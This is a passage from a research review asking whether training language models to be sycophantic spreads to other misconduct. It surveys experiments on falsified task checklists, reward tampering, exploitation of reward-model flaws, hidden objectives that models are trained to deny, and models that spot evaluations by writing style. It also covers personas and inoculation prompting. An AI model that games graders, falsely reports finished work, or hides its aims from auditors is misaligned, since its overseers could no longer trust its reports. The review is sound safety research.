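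McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o mini, replacing politics with philosophy to comply with OpenAI's fine-tuning rules. At each stage, the current model attempted the next task until it had generated a fixed number of output tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the attempts that earned a high reward and moved to the next stage. They ended a run if a stage produced fewer than ten such attempts. In a second version, the model saw its reward after each attempt, reflected on it and tried again, up to five attempts in all. The table shows the number of successful attempts in each of three runs.

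| Task | Budget (tokens) | Standard training | Training with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing about philosophy | 100,000 | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Overrating poems | 500,000 | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| False checklist, first version | 1,500,000 | under 10, under 10, 19 | 12, 45, 5 |
| False checklist, second version | 100,000 | not reached, not reached, 342 | 78, 144, not reached |

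Misconduct spread more easily between two nearly identical tasks than from flattery to lying about completed work. Under standard training, a model that had learned both agreement and flattery still produced very few false checklists, even with the largest budget. In the one run that got further, learning the first version of the checklist task made the second easy, with 342 successes from a fifteenth of the budget. Even learning to agree about philosophy led to few successes at overrating poems, which fits the evidence that agreement and praise are separate.

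No model from the standard runs tampered with its reward. Tampering occurred in two of the three runs with reflection, but very rarely. McKee-Reid and colleagues warn that their experiment was small and covered only one model, so a larger budget might have given a different result.

The tests without fine-tuning suggest that pressure to raise a visible score can produce some of this misconduct without sycophancy training. When models could see their reward and try again, GPT-4o mini falsified the second checklist in 2% of runs, and stronger models did so in up to 97%. Without this chance to reflect, GPT-4o mini never did so in about 10,000 attempts.

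### Training on a sycophantic character

Su and colleagues used a simpler method than a series of rewarded tasks. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on replies that GPT-5 had written in character. One character was evil, one was sycophantic, and one confidently made up facts. For each character, GPT-5 answered 6,000 questions on each of three topics: health, careers and car maintenance.

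In one health question, a user's ankle hurts after cold showers. The evil reply expresses hope that the pain will get worse and advises ignoring it. The fabricating reply names a made-up illness and recommends enchanted copper anklets. The sycophantic reply calls the question "an incredibly perceptive observation" and keeps up the praise throughout, but its medical content is much the same as the sound reply's. It explains that cold narrows the blood vessels and suggests seeing a doctor.

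Su and colleagues report consistent results in all three subject areas and infer from this that the models learned general dispositions rather than habits tied to a topic. They also conclude that training on a character causes stronger and more transferable misalignment than training on incorrect advice, while leaving general abilities largely intact.

That conclusion is better supported for the evil character than for the sycophantic one. The study's misalignment score, like Wang and colleagues' main one, counts malice and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts but not factual errors. If the ankle reply is typical, the sycophantic data contains little that would teach a model malice or bad advice. The analysis of the models' activations uses only the evil character, so it doesn't test whether training on flattery moves a model towards malice. The study is better evidence that a model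 can learn a flattering manner from data on any of several subjects than that flattery leads to worse conduct.

A sycophantic model could still do harm when the user supplies the harmful idea. A reply that endorsed a user's plan to commit fraud would count toward the misalignment score. But an open question, such as how to make money quickly, contains no plan to endorse, so a model that would endorse the fraud could pass a test made up of such questions.

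### Small changes after training on agreement

The most direct evidence against a spread comes from Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*. They fine-tuned two GPT-OSS models (20 and 120 billion parameters) and two Qwen3 models (30 and 235 billion). The training data came from an existing set of multiple-choice questions in which the sycophantic answer matches the user's stated views. The set gives only the answers, so GPT-5 mini wrote full replies around them. The researchers trained three versions of each model on different parts of the set, including politics and language research.

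They then ran four kinds of misconduct tests:

- **Truthfulness:** 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.
- **Harmful requests:** requests in six categories, including violence, disinformation and illegal goods.
- **Free-form questions:** 72 questions, including ones about wishes, power and medical advice, with 100 replies to each.
- **Deception:** factual questions under instructions that variously forbade, allowed, rewarded or punished lying, and questions about the model's own identity.

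Misconduct rose by less than 5 percentage points on these tests. The result for harmful requests is the most surprising. Complying with a dangerous request is an obvious way to please a user, so a general tendency to please should have increased compliance.

An increase of less than 5 points could still matter, because a well-behaved model gives almost no malicious answers to the free-form questions, and a rise to 3% or 4% would be a real change. Baek and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. The Qwen models were probably not just hard to corrupt, since Domingues and colleagues made two other Qwen3 models clearly more hostile and deceptive by training them on narrow sets of flawed data.

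Sycophancy training did change one behavior, the use of type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles). Baek and colleagues also trained the models on invented documents claiming that language models add type hints only when researchers are evaluating them. They then paired programming questions with paragraphs written either in a researcher's technical style or in ordinary language, and measured how closely the type hints tracked the style. Sycophancy training made the type hints track the style significantly more closely in three of the four models. The effect was weaker in the smallest, GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.089).

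Baek and colleagues interpret this as support for their view that models sometimes misbehave in experiments because they are acting out what researchers expect. A simpler explanation is that the sycophancy data rewards a model for working out who the user is and adjusting its answer, so the model gets better at using clues such as writing style. That could happen without the model responding to evaluation in particular.

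The change complicates the reassuring results, because a model that recognises tests more easily might behave better in them than elsewhere, which would make its misconduct scores too low. The type-hint experiment shows only that the models distinguish the two styles better, so it is still unclear whether they also hide misconduct.

### Pleasing a flawed reward model

A model can also learn to write replies that its grader scores highly, even when they are of no use to the person it is talking to. In reinforcement learning, the grader is often a reward model, a second model trained to predict which replies people would prefer. In an extreme case, Marks and colleagues trained a Claude Haiku model on documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025). According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain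 chocolate, even when it is unsuitable, and lower scores to replies that encourage people to see a doctor.

Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and held back the other five. The model exploited those five too, so it had apparently learned something more general than 47 separate habits, perhaps a tendency to do whatever reward models score highly.

The spread is less surprising than it sounds because the documents had already described the five flaws, so the model only had to apply those descriptions. A stricter test used preferences that the model first encountered in the prompt. The prompt contained several news articles and a question about one of them. A different article mentioned that a reward model favoured, for example, bullet points. The researchers compared this with cases where the same kind of preference belonged to someone else, such as an academic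 reviewer. During training, the gap between how often the model followed reward models' preferences and how often it followed those of people such as reviewers grew by 11 percentage points, so the behaviour did spread to new flaws, but only modestly.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work on Llama 3.3 70B, using preference optimization instead of reinforcement learning. Each training pair contrasted a reply that exploited many flaws with one that exploited few. The training made the model exploit both the trained and the held-back flaws more often. But for preferences introduced in the prompt, the increase was small and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

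They also tried supervised fine-tuning on only the high-reward replies. The model then exploited the flaws it was trained on more often than before, but the held-out flaws less often. They suggest that some of the training replies passed up a chance to exploit a held-out flaw, and the model learned to do the same by imitating them. In a preference pair, neither reply exploits the held-out flaw, so the model learns nothing about that flaw from the difference between them, but it still learns to exploit flaws in general.

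Learning to please the reward model did not automatically make Llama secretive about doing so. One of the 52 flaws was that reward models supposedly penalise any admission that a model's behaviour comes from flawed training, so a model seeking a high reward should have kept quiet. Yet Llama told a curious user that its odd habits came from flaws in reward models, and even mentioned that it was supposed to avoid admitting this. It stopped making such admissions only after the researchers trained it further, specifically to hide its aim.

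This behaviour is sycophancy only in a loose sense. If sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, a model that adds chocolate to a hummus recipe has become less sycophantic, because someone who asks for hummus doesn't want chocolate in it.

### Searching for side effects

A fixed set of tests can miss misconduct that nobody thought to look for. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, offer a broader check. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 behaviours, including flattery and deference to users, and to deny it when asked. A second model questioned each version to find out what it was hiding. A judge model searched 11,060 of these conversations for odd behaviour other than the planted one.

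The researchers could reproduce only one such behaviour, in which the model sometimes wrote the user's next message after finishing its own reply. They traced this to an error in the training data, corrected it and retrained the affected models. The judge's other findings recurred in less than 1% of about 17,000 further attempts. If flattery or deference had come with open malice, the researchers would probably have found it in a search this large.

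It could more easily have missed something subtle. The questioner was looking for the planted behaviour, and hidden tendencies are hard to find even when people know one exists. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a contest to work out what Marks and colleagues' model had learned, some teams failed after tens of hours of work. One of the two methods for planting behaviours also mixed the demonstrations with an equal number of ordinary conversations, and Dubiński and colleagues found that such mixing can hide misconduct from standard questions.

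Three of the retrained models did show some decline when examined more closely. They sometimes invented facts they couldn't know, went off topic or produced inappropriate content. Sheshadri and colleagues regard this as normal for narrow fine-tuning on a model of this size. None of the three had been trained to flatter or defer, though two had related habits, an optimistic slant and growing cheerfulness. One invented fact was the number of parameters in "PRISM-4", the fictional system the models were playing. All three had learned their behaviour from made-up reports about PRISM-4, so the training itself may have encouraged such inventions.

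### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the training data. Baek and colleagues trained models to side with users on matters of opinion, where agreeing often doesn't mean endorsing an error. Su and colleagues' sycophantic replies added lavish praise but, at least in the ankle example, still gave sound advice. Denison and colleagues also started with opinions, but later rewarded plain lies about whether work had been done. Baek and colleagues' experiment is close to the first stage of Denison and colleagues' training alone, so the two results are compatible. A model may need to be rewarded for lying before it moves on to more serious cheating.

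None of these experiments trained a model only to endorse users' factual mistakes, which seems the form of sycophancy most likely to weaken honesty in general. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the forms of sycophancy can change separately, so the small changes after training on opinions don't show that training a model to endorse false medical claims would be equally harmless.

The training method also affects the results. In the Llama replication, training on the contrast between good and bad replies affected flaws outside the training set, while imitating the good replies didn't. Blank and colleagues found that training on neutral-looking preference pairs passes on sycophancy more strongly than imitating the preferred replies does. Su and colleagues and Baek and colleagues both used imitation, so they may have underestimated what preference optimization on sycophantic data would do.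 The method can't explain all the differences between studies, though, because the model in the GPT-4o mini experiment, which followed Denison and colleagues' procedure, also learned by imitating replies, in that case its own successful attempts.

Finally, the studies count different things as misconduct. A model can rewrite reward code or put chocolate in hummus to get a higher score, without any ill will. Baek and colleagues used free-form questions that mainly test for ill will, and a model that games its grader can pass such tests, as Wang and colleagues' cheating version of GPT-4o did. A developer who wants to know whether a sycophantic update has made a chatbot unsafe should therefore include tests in which users propose something harmful and tests in which a false report would earn a better score.

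## Why traits might shift together, and the rival explanations

Training on faults such as bad advice often makes a model more sycophantic, while training on sycophancy has mostly spread little to other misconduct. One explanation for such links is that a model uses its training data to work out what kind of character it is playing. If flatterers in human writing also tend to lie, a model trained to flatter may start to lie as well. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the fullest statement of this idea, though they credit earlier writers with proposing it. The argument has five steps:

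1. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate many characters.
2. The assistant is one of those characters.
3. Fine-tuning data are evidence about what the assistant is like.
4. In human writing, some traits tend to occur in the same characters.
5. Evidence that the assistant has one trait therefore makes the model show the others too.

In its *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same work, Anthropic says it is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is a complete explanation.

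### Does pre-training teach characters?

To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Marks and colleagues argue that predicting enough text of this kind teaches a model to simulate people, including flatterers.

The best evidence that this happens early comes from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who found usable persona vectors after 0.22% of OLMo-3's pre-training. They built vectors for sycophancy, evil, impoliteness and humour. A model at that stage can't follow a system prompt, so they described a person called Alex who had one of these traits and asked what Alex would do in various situations. The traits didn't all develop together. Steering towards evil reached nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while steering towards humour still had little effect at the end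 of pre-training. They found similar results in Apertus-8B from its earliest available checkpoint.

However, a vector represents a single trait rather than a whole character, and this study examined traits one at a time. Its only hint that traits cluster is that the vectors for evil and impoliteness changed in parallel during OLMo-3's pre-training. The sycophancy vector changed little, which gives no sign that the model links sycophancy with evil.

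The sycophant that a model learns about in pre-training may also differ from the sycophantic assistant. The sycophantic texts about Alex rarely contained emotional validation, partly because of how the prompts were written. Finished assistants often validate users' feelings, and social sycophancy rose sharply after pre-training in the models that Yang and colleagues tested. Some of an assistant's sycophancy may therefore come from examples of how assistants talk rather than from characters in books.

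### Is the assistant one of those characters?

Claude sometimes refers to "our ancestors" when it explains human biology. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic had no reason to train for this, so the model probably took it from text about people. Marks and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm are active on pre-training text in which people show those traits. Adding these features to a model's activations makes the assistant show the traits too.

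However, not everything in an assistant comes from pre-training. One cited study found that just under 1% of features were specific to the chat-trained model. Such features often concern refusals and responses to false information, and sycophantic agreement is one such response.

The assistant's preferences also affect text that isn't in its voice. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the pre-trained model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%, so chat training had also changed how the model wrote the user's text.

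A model might even be sycophantic without playing a sycophantic character. Marks and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model to keep users engaged. The model might learn to switch to whichever character each user likes best. The model as a whole would then please users even though none of its characters was trying to, and sycophancy could rise without any fixed set of other traits changing with it.

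Marks and colleagues treat mistakes unlike a human's, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, as cases where the model portrays its character badly. This is reasonable, but it makes their idea harder to refute, because almost any behaviour that doesn't fit a character could be explained as a poor performance of one.

### Do models treat training data as evidence?

According to the persona selection model, the effect of a training example depends on what sort of character would give that reply to that message. Suppose a company wants a model to keep its system prompt secret. The model could say it can't share the prompt, or it could claim not to have one. Both keep the secret, but only the second is a lie, so training on it should make the assistant more willing to lie. By the same reasoning, training a model to praise bad poems should make it less honest, while training it to praise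 good ones should not.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested this idea against a simpler one, that training on a narrow task happens to alter parts of the network also involved in other behaviours. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same replies twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the replies were identical, any difference in activations reflected the model's representation of the speaker. The directions for this difference overlapped heavily across four unrelated topics.

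Removing these shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four subjects also caused more broad misconduct than expected, which makes sense if recklessness across many subjects is stronger evidence of a speaker's general character than recklessness about money alone.

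But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there may have been little bad behaviour left to spread. Another result goes against the character explanation. Models trained on insecure code written for teaching, which is weaker evidence of malice, gave misaligned answers slightly more often (4.5% to 8.0%) than models trained on unexplained insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%). All the tests used one model, and none measured sycophancy.

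Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often fine-tuned models showed a persona on the subject of their training data and on other subjects. Across Qwen and Llama models of several sizes, the two rates followed roughly one line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on other subjects) ≈ *a* + *b* Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, and *b* is the slope of the line. Changing the learning rate or training length mostly moved models along the line. Training only the later layers made the line flatter for unsafe behaviour, so models learned the behaviour strongly on the training subject but showed it less elsewhere. The data had the same implications whichever layers were trained, so those implications can't alone determine how far a trait spreads.

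### Do traits cluster in human writing?

If a model learns from human writing which faults go together, stories about villains should teach it several faults at once. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text linked to the features behind emergent misalignment and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misbehave, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from the same material did, even in other models.

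Defenders of the character explanation could reply that a villainous answer in the assistant's own voice is strong evidence about the assistant's character, while a story about a villain is none. The phrasing of model-written text may also matter, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Even if the reply is right, it is unclear which faults accompany flattery. Flatterers in fiction include scheming courtiers, doting grandparents and nervous employees. What a model infers from flattery depends on how much weight it gives to each kind of character.

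### A worked example

Suppose a model considers three characters that the assistant might be. Before training, it gives the candid adviser a probability of 0.90, the people-pleaser 0.08 and the manipulator 0.02. They flatter users with probabilities of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.60. After one flattering reply, Bayes' rule gives each character *c* a new probability:

P(*c* | flattery) = P(*c*) P(flattery | *c*) / P(flattery)

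The numerator is 0.045 for the adviser, 0.064 for the people-pleaser and 0.012 for the manipulator. Their sum, 0.121, is P(flattery), and dividing each numerator by it gives new probabilities of about 0.37, 0.53 and 0.10.

Suppose the three characters give harmful advice with probabilities of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.60. The expected rate of harmful advice then rises from 2.3% before the reply to 7.9% after it, although the reply contained no harmful advice. The manipulator accounts for three quarters of the new rate, even though its probability is only 0.10.

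The result therefore depends heavily on the manipulator's starting probability. If the manipulator starts at 0.05 and the adviser at 0.87, harmful advice rises from 4.1% to 14.8%. If they start at 0.002 and 0.918, it rises only from 1.3% to 2.8%.

More flattery doesn't keep making things worse. The table treats each reply as independent evidence.

| Flattering replies | Candid adviser | People-pleaser | Manipulator | Harmful advice |
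|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 7.9% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 6.2% |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.8% |

The people-pleaser flatters more often than the manipulator, so a long run of flattery is evidence for the people-pleaser, who is mostly harmless. This could explain why misconduct rose so little when Baek and colleagues trained models on sycophantic agreement. But if the manipulator also flattered 80% of the time, the rate of harmful advice would rise towards 14.4% and stay there. Nobody has measured these probabilities in a real model, so the character explanation is consistent with either a large or a small spread.

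Whatever the starting probabilities, this explanation predicts that one flattering reply multiplies the rate of harmful advice by the same factor as one harmful reply multiplies the rate of flattery, provided that a given character's flattery and harmful advice are independent of each other. In the example, both factors are 3.4, and one harmful reply raises the rate of flattery from 12% to 41%. The rarer behaviour rises less in percentage points, which fits the general pattern in the experiments, where training on harmful data often raised sycophancy clearly but training on sycophancy barely raised harm.

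### What the rivals predict

Other explanations don't require the model to infer a character at all. They make different predictions about what happens when training raises sycophancy:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Inferred character | Traits typical of sycophantic people rise, even if the data never show them |
| General compliance | The model obeys more requests, including harmful ones, but shows no unprompted malice |
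| Positive tone | Praise and warmth rise and harshness falls |
| Several traits in the data | Only the traits that the examples display rise |
| Judge halo | Scores rise together only when one judge rates the same replies |
| Traces of a teacher model | The student picks up the teacher's traits, even from examples that don't show them |

Some sycophancy looks like compliance with what a conversation seems to call for. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with users 93% of the time when the prompt set up a casual chat between friends, 5% under a neutral prompt, and 2% under a prompt requesting an expert's honest assessment. A friendly prompt could also elicit a friendly character, so this result fits both explanations. Baek and colleagues found that sycophancy training barely increased compliance with harmful requests, which is clearer evidence against general compliance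 as the explanation.

Positive tone fits the finding that steering Claude towards calm raised sycophancy but reduced blackmail, though a harmless people-pleaser would fit it too.

It is often hard to rule out that the training data taught several traits directly. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 sycophantic replies to prompts that began with a trigger, such as a rare word, and 500 ordinary replies to prompts without it. Sycophancy rose sharply when the trigger was present and stayed near its original level otherwise. The trigger may have switched on a character, but a single learned habit would give the same result, because the researchers scored each model on the trait in its own training data.

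A halo effect could inflate links in studies like this one, where the same judge model scores both the trait and misalignment, but not in Domingues and colleagues' study, which used separate questions for each fault.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds another possibility, that harmful training makes a model worse at keeping characters distinct. Traits could then shift together because the characters have become more alike. To test this, the researchers ask models to play varied characters and fill in personality questionnaires, before and after fine-tuning. If they are right, a damaged model playing a blunt critic should sound more like its default self than it did before.

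### Traces of a teacher model

A model can also pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) uses a similar set-up. A system prompt gives one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the teacher, a strong preference for an animal, such as the owl. The teacher generates thousands of replies with no visible connection to the animal, and a second copy, the student, trains on them. The student then tends to favour the same animal.

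If a sycophantic teacher model is also careless, its student could become both without inferring anything about people who flatter. Subliminal learning of this kind works poorly between different models. The character explanation does not easily explain this, because most models learn from similar human writing and so should all be able to recognise the same character.

Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in preference data that does carry over to other models. Their method, logit-linear selection, gives each pair of replies a weight, which *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) writes as

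*w* = [log *p*(*y*₊ | *x*, *s*) − log *p*(*y*₋ | *x*, *s*)] − [log *p*(*y*₊ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₋ | *x*)]

Here *x* is the user's message, *y*₊ and *y*₋ are the preferred and rejected replies, and *s* is a system prompt that describes a trait. Suppose a model normally gives the preferred reply a log-probability 2.0 higher than the rejected one, and the gap grows to 2.5 when *s* is an instruction to be sycophantic. The weight is then 0.5, so a sycophantic model would favour the preferred reply slightly more than usual, even if neither reply looks sycophantic.

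*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* used a small OLMo 2 model to weight 740,000 ordinary preference pairs for sycophancy and selected 25,000 of them. Training on the selected pairs raised sycophancy more than training on random pairs did. Blank and colleagues found that this method worked on ordinary preference data but not on OLMo 3's two-teacher pairs.

The formula is close to the Bayesian calculation in the worked example. Both compare how likely a character with the trait is to give a reply with how likely the model normally is to give it. Logit-linear selection is therefore more a version of the character explanation than a rival to it. In this version, the evidence is too faint for a reader to notice.

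### Inoculation prompting as a test

Inoculation prompting means asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then leaving that request out when people use the model. Marks and colleagues compare it to a school play, where a child praised for playing a bully learns to act rather than to bully. In the worked example, if a prompt asks for flattery and all three characters comply 95% of the time, a flattering reply doesn't change each character's probability, so harmful advice stays at 2.3%.

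Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that beginning training prompts with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code. A placebo prompt stating only that the model writes code for users did not help.

They also tested whether a character's name could protect a model from picking up a trait in training. They taught Qwen2.5-7B that Alice writes in capitals and Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on replies in capitalised Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" to the training prompts was about as effective as asking for Spanish directly at limiting how much the model learned to reply in Spanish. "You are Alice" was less effective at limiting capitals. A model can therefore use what it knows about a character to interpret training data, but it doesn't always do so.

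Tan and colleagues suggest a mechanism that doesn't involve characters: asking for a behavior in the prompt makes a reply that shows it less surprising, so training has less to change. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, confirmed that inoculation prompts lower a model's prediction error on malicious replies, from 3.70 to 3.36 on average. But lower surprise can't be the only way to protect a model. Adding the persona vector for evil to the activations during training, then removing it afterwards, also reduced the evil the model learned, even though it raised the prediction error to 3.97.

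### Inoculating against sycophancy

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) report the most informative sycophancy experiment in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. They trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which a user gives the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks whether it is right. The user is always right, and the reply praises them, confirms the answer and works through the steps. Without inoculation, the model also learned to confirm wrong answers.

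Prompts that told the model the user was correct, such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct", mostly reduced this sycophantic agreement on these problems and on other tasks. They usually also lowered accuracy slightly on the original problems. Prompts that asked for praise reduced how much the model praised users, but mostly left sycophantic agreement unchanged or increased it.

This difference is evidence against the idea that the model learned a single people-pleasing character. Nothing in the training replies was false, so lavish praise was the main sign that the assistant was a flatterer. A prompt that asks for praise provides another explanation for it, so if the model had been learning a single character, the prompt should have reduced agreement with wrong answers too. The results fit better with two separate habits that the same examples happened to teach. Vennemeyer and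 colleagues similarly found separate vectors for praise and agreement.

However, the method is sensitive to wording. Changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective, though the two instructions mean nearly the same thing. This sensitivity weakens the evidence from a failure with one set of praise prompts.

Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on openly sycophantic replies, which gave it a sycophancy score of 94.1 out of 100. Adding an inoculation prompt that asked for sycophancy reduced the score to an average of 5.6 across nine prompts, each used alone throughout training. When they instead drew at random from three such prompts, the score was 41.1. The prompts should all explain the replies about equally well, so the weaker result with varied prompts suggests that the model partly learns to connect the behaviour with a prompt's exact wording.

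Their experiments with malicious replies written in capitals support the same conclusion. A single prompt asking for evil also prevented most of the capitalization the model would otherwise have learned, though the prompt hadn't mentioned capitals. But a connection with a string of words isn't enough by itself to produce the effect, because neutral prompts reduced the evil the model learned by only about 5%.

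Grant and colleagues also tested whether protection against one trait extends to another. Adding the vector for evil while training on sycophantic replies reduced sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2. Adding the sycophancy vector at the same strength while training on evil replies reduced evil only from 91.7 to 81.4. The character explanation would account for this difference if manipulative people usually flatter others but few people who flatter are malicious. However, a vector this strong can also interfere with learning in general, and the evil vector may interfere more.

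Inoculation doesn't remove the trait. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models whose training data would otherwise have led them to identify as Hitler. These models still gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, compared with 11% without inoculation. The rate rose under a system prompt to adopt a helpful, honest and harmless character, whereas the character explanation predicts a fall. The inoculation prompt also included an instruction to "adopt" a character, so the similar wording may have triggered the behaviour.

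Two newer methods try to limit such leaks. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, pair a small set of clean examples with varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait, and repeat those examples more often. This reduced leaks more than ordinary inoculation did in all six set-ups, including one where Mistral Small was trained to introduce itself using replies that were also sycophantic. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replace the written request with an invented token, so that users can't bring the behaviour back by asking for it. Their method works for cheating on tasks but fails for sycophancy.

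Neither Wichers and colleagues nor Dymkiewicz and colleagues checked whether inoculation against sycophancy also prevented broader misconduct. To test the character explanation better, researchers could train a model to endorse users' dangerous mistakes, with and without a prompt that asks for endorsement, then measure lying and malice in conversations where the user makes no claim. If the model infers a character, the prompt should keep lying and malice from increasing. If the model is becoming more compliant in general, it should obey more harmful requests with or without the prompt, because endorsing a mistake on request is also compliance.
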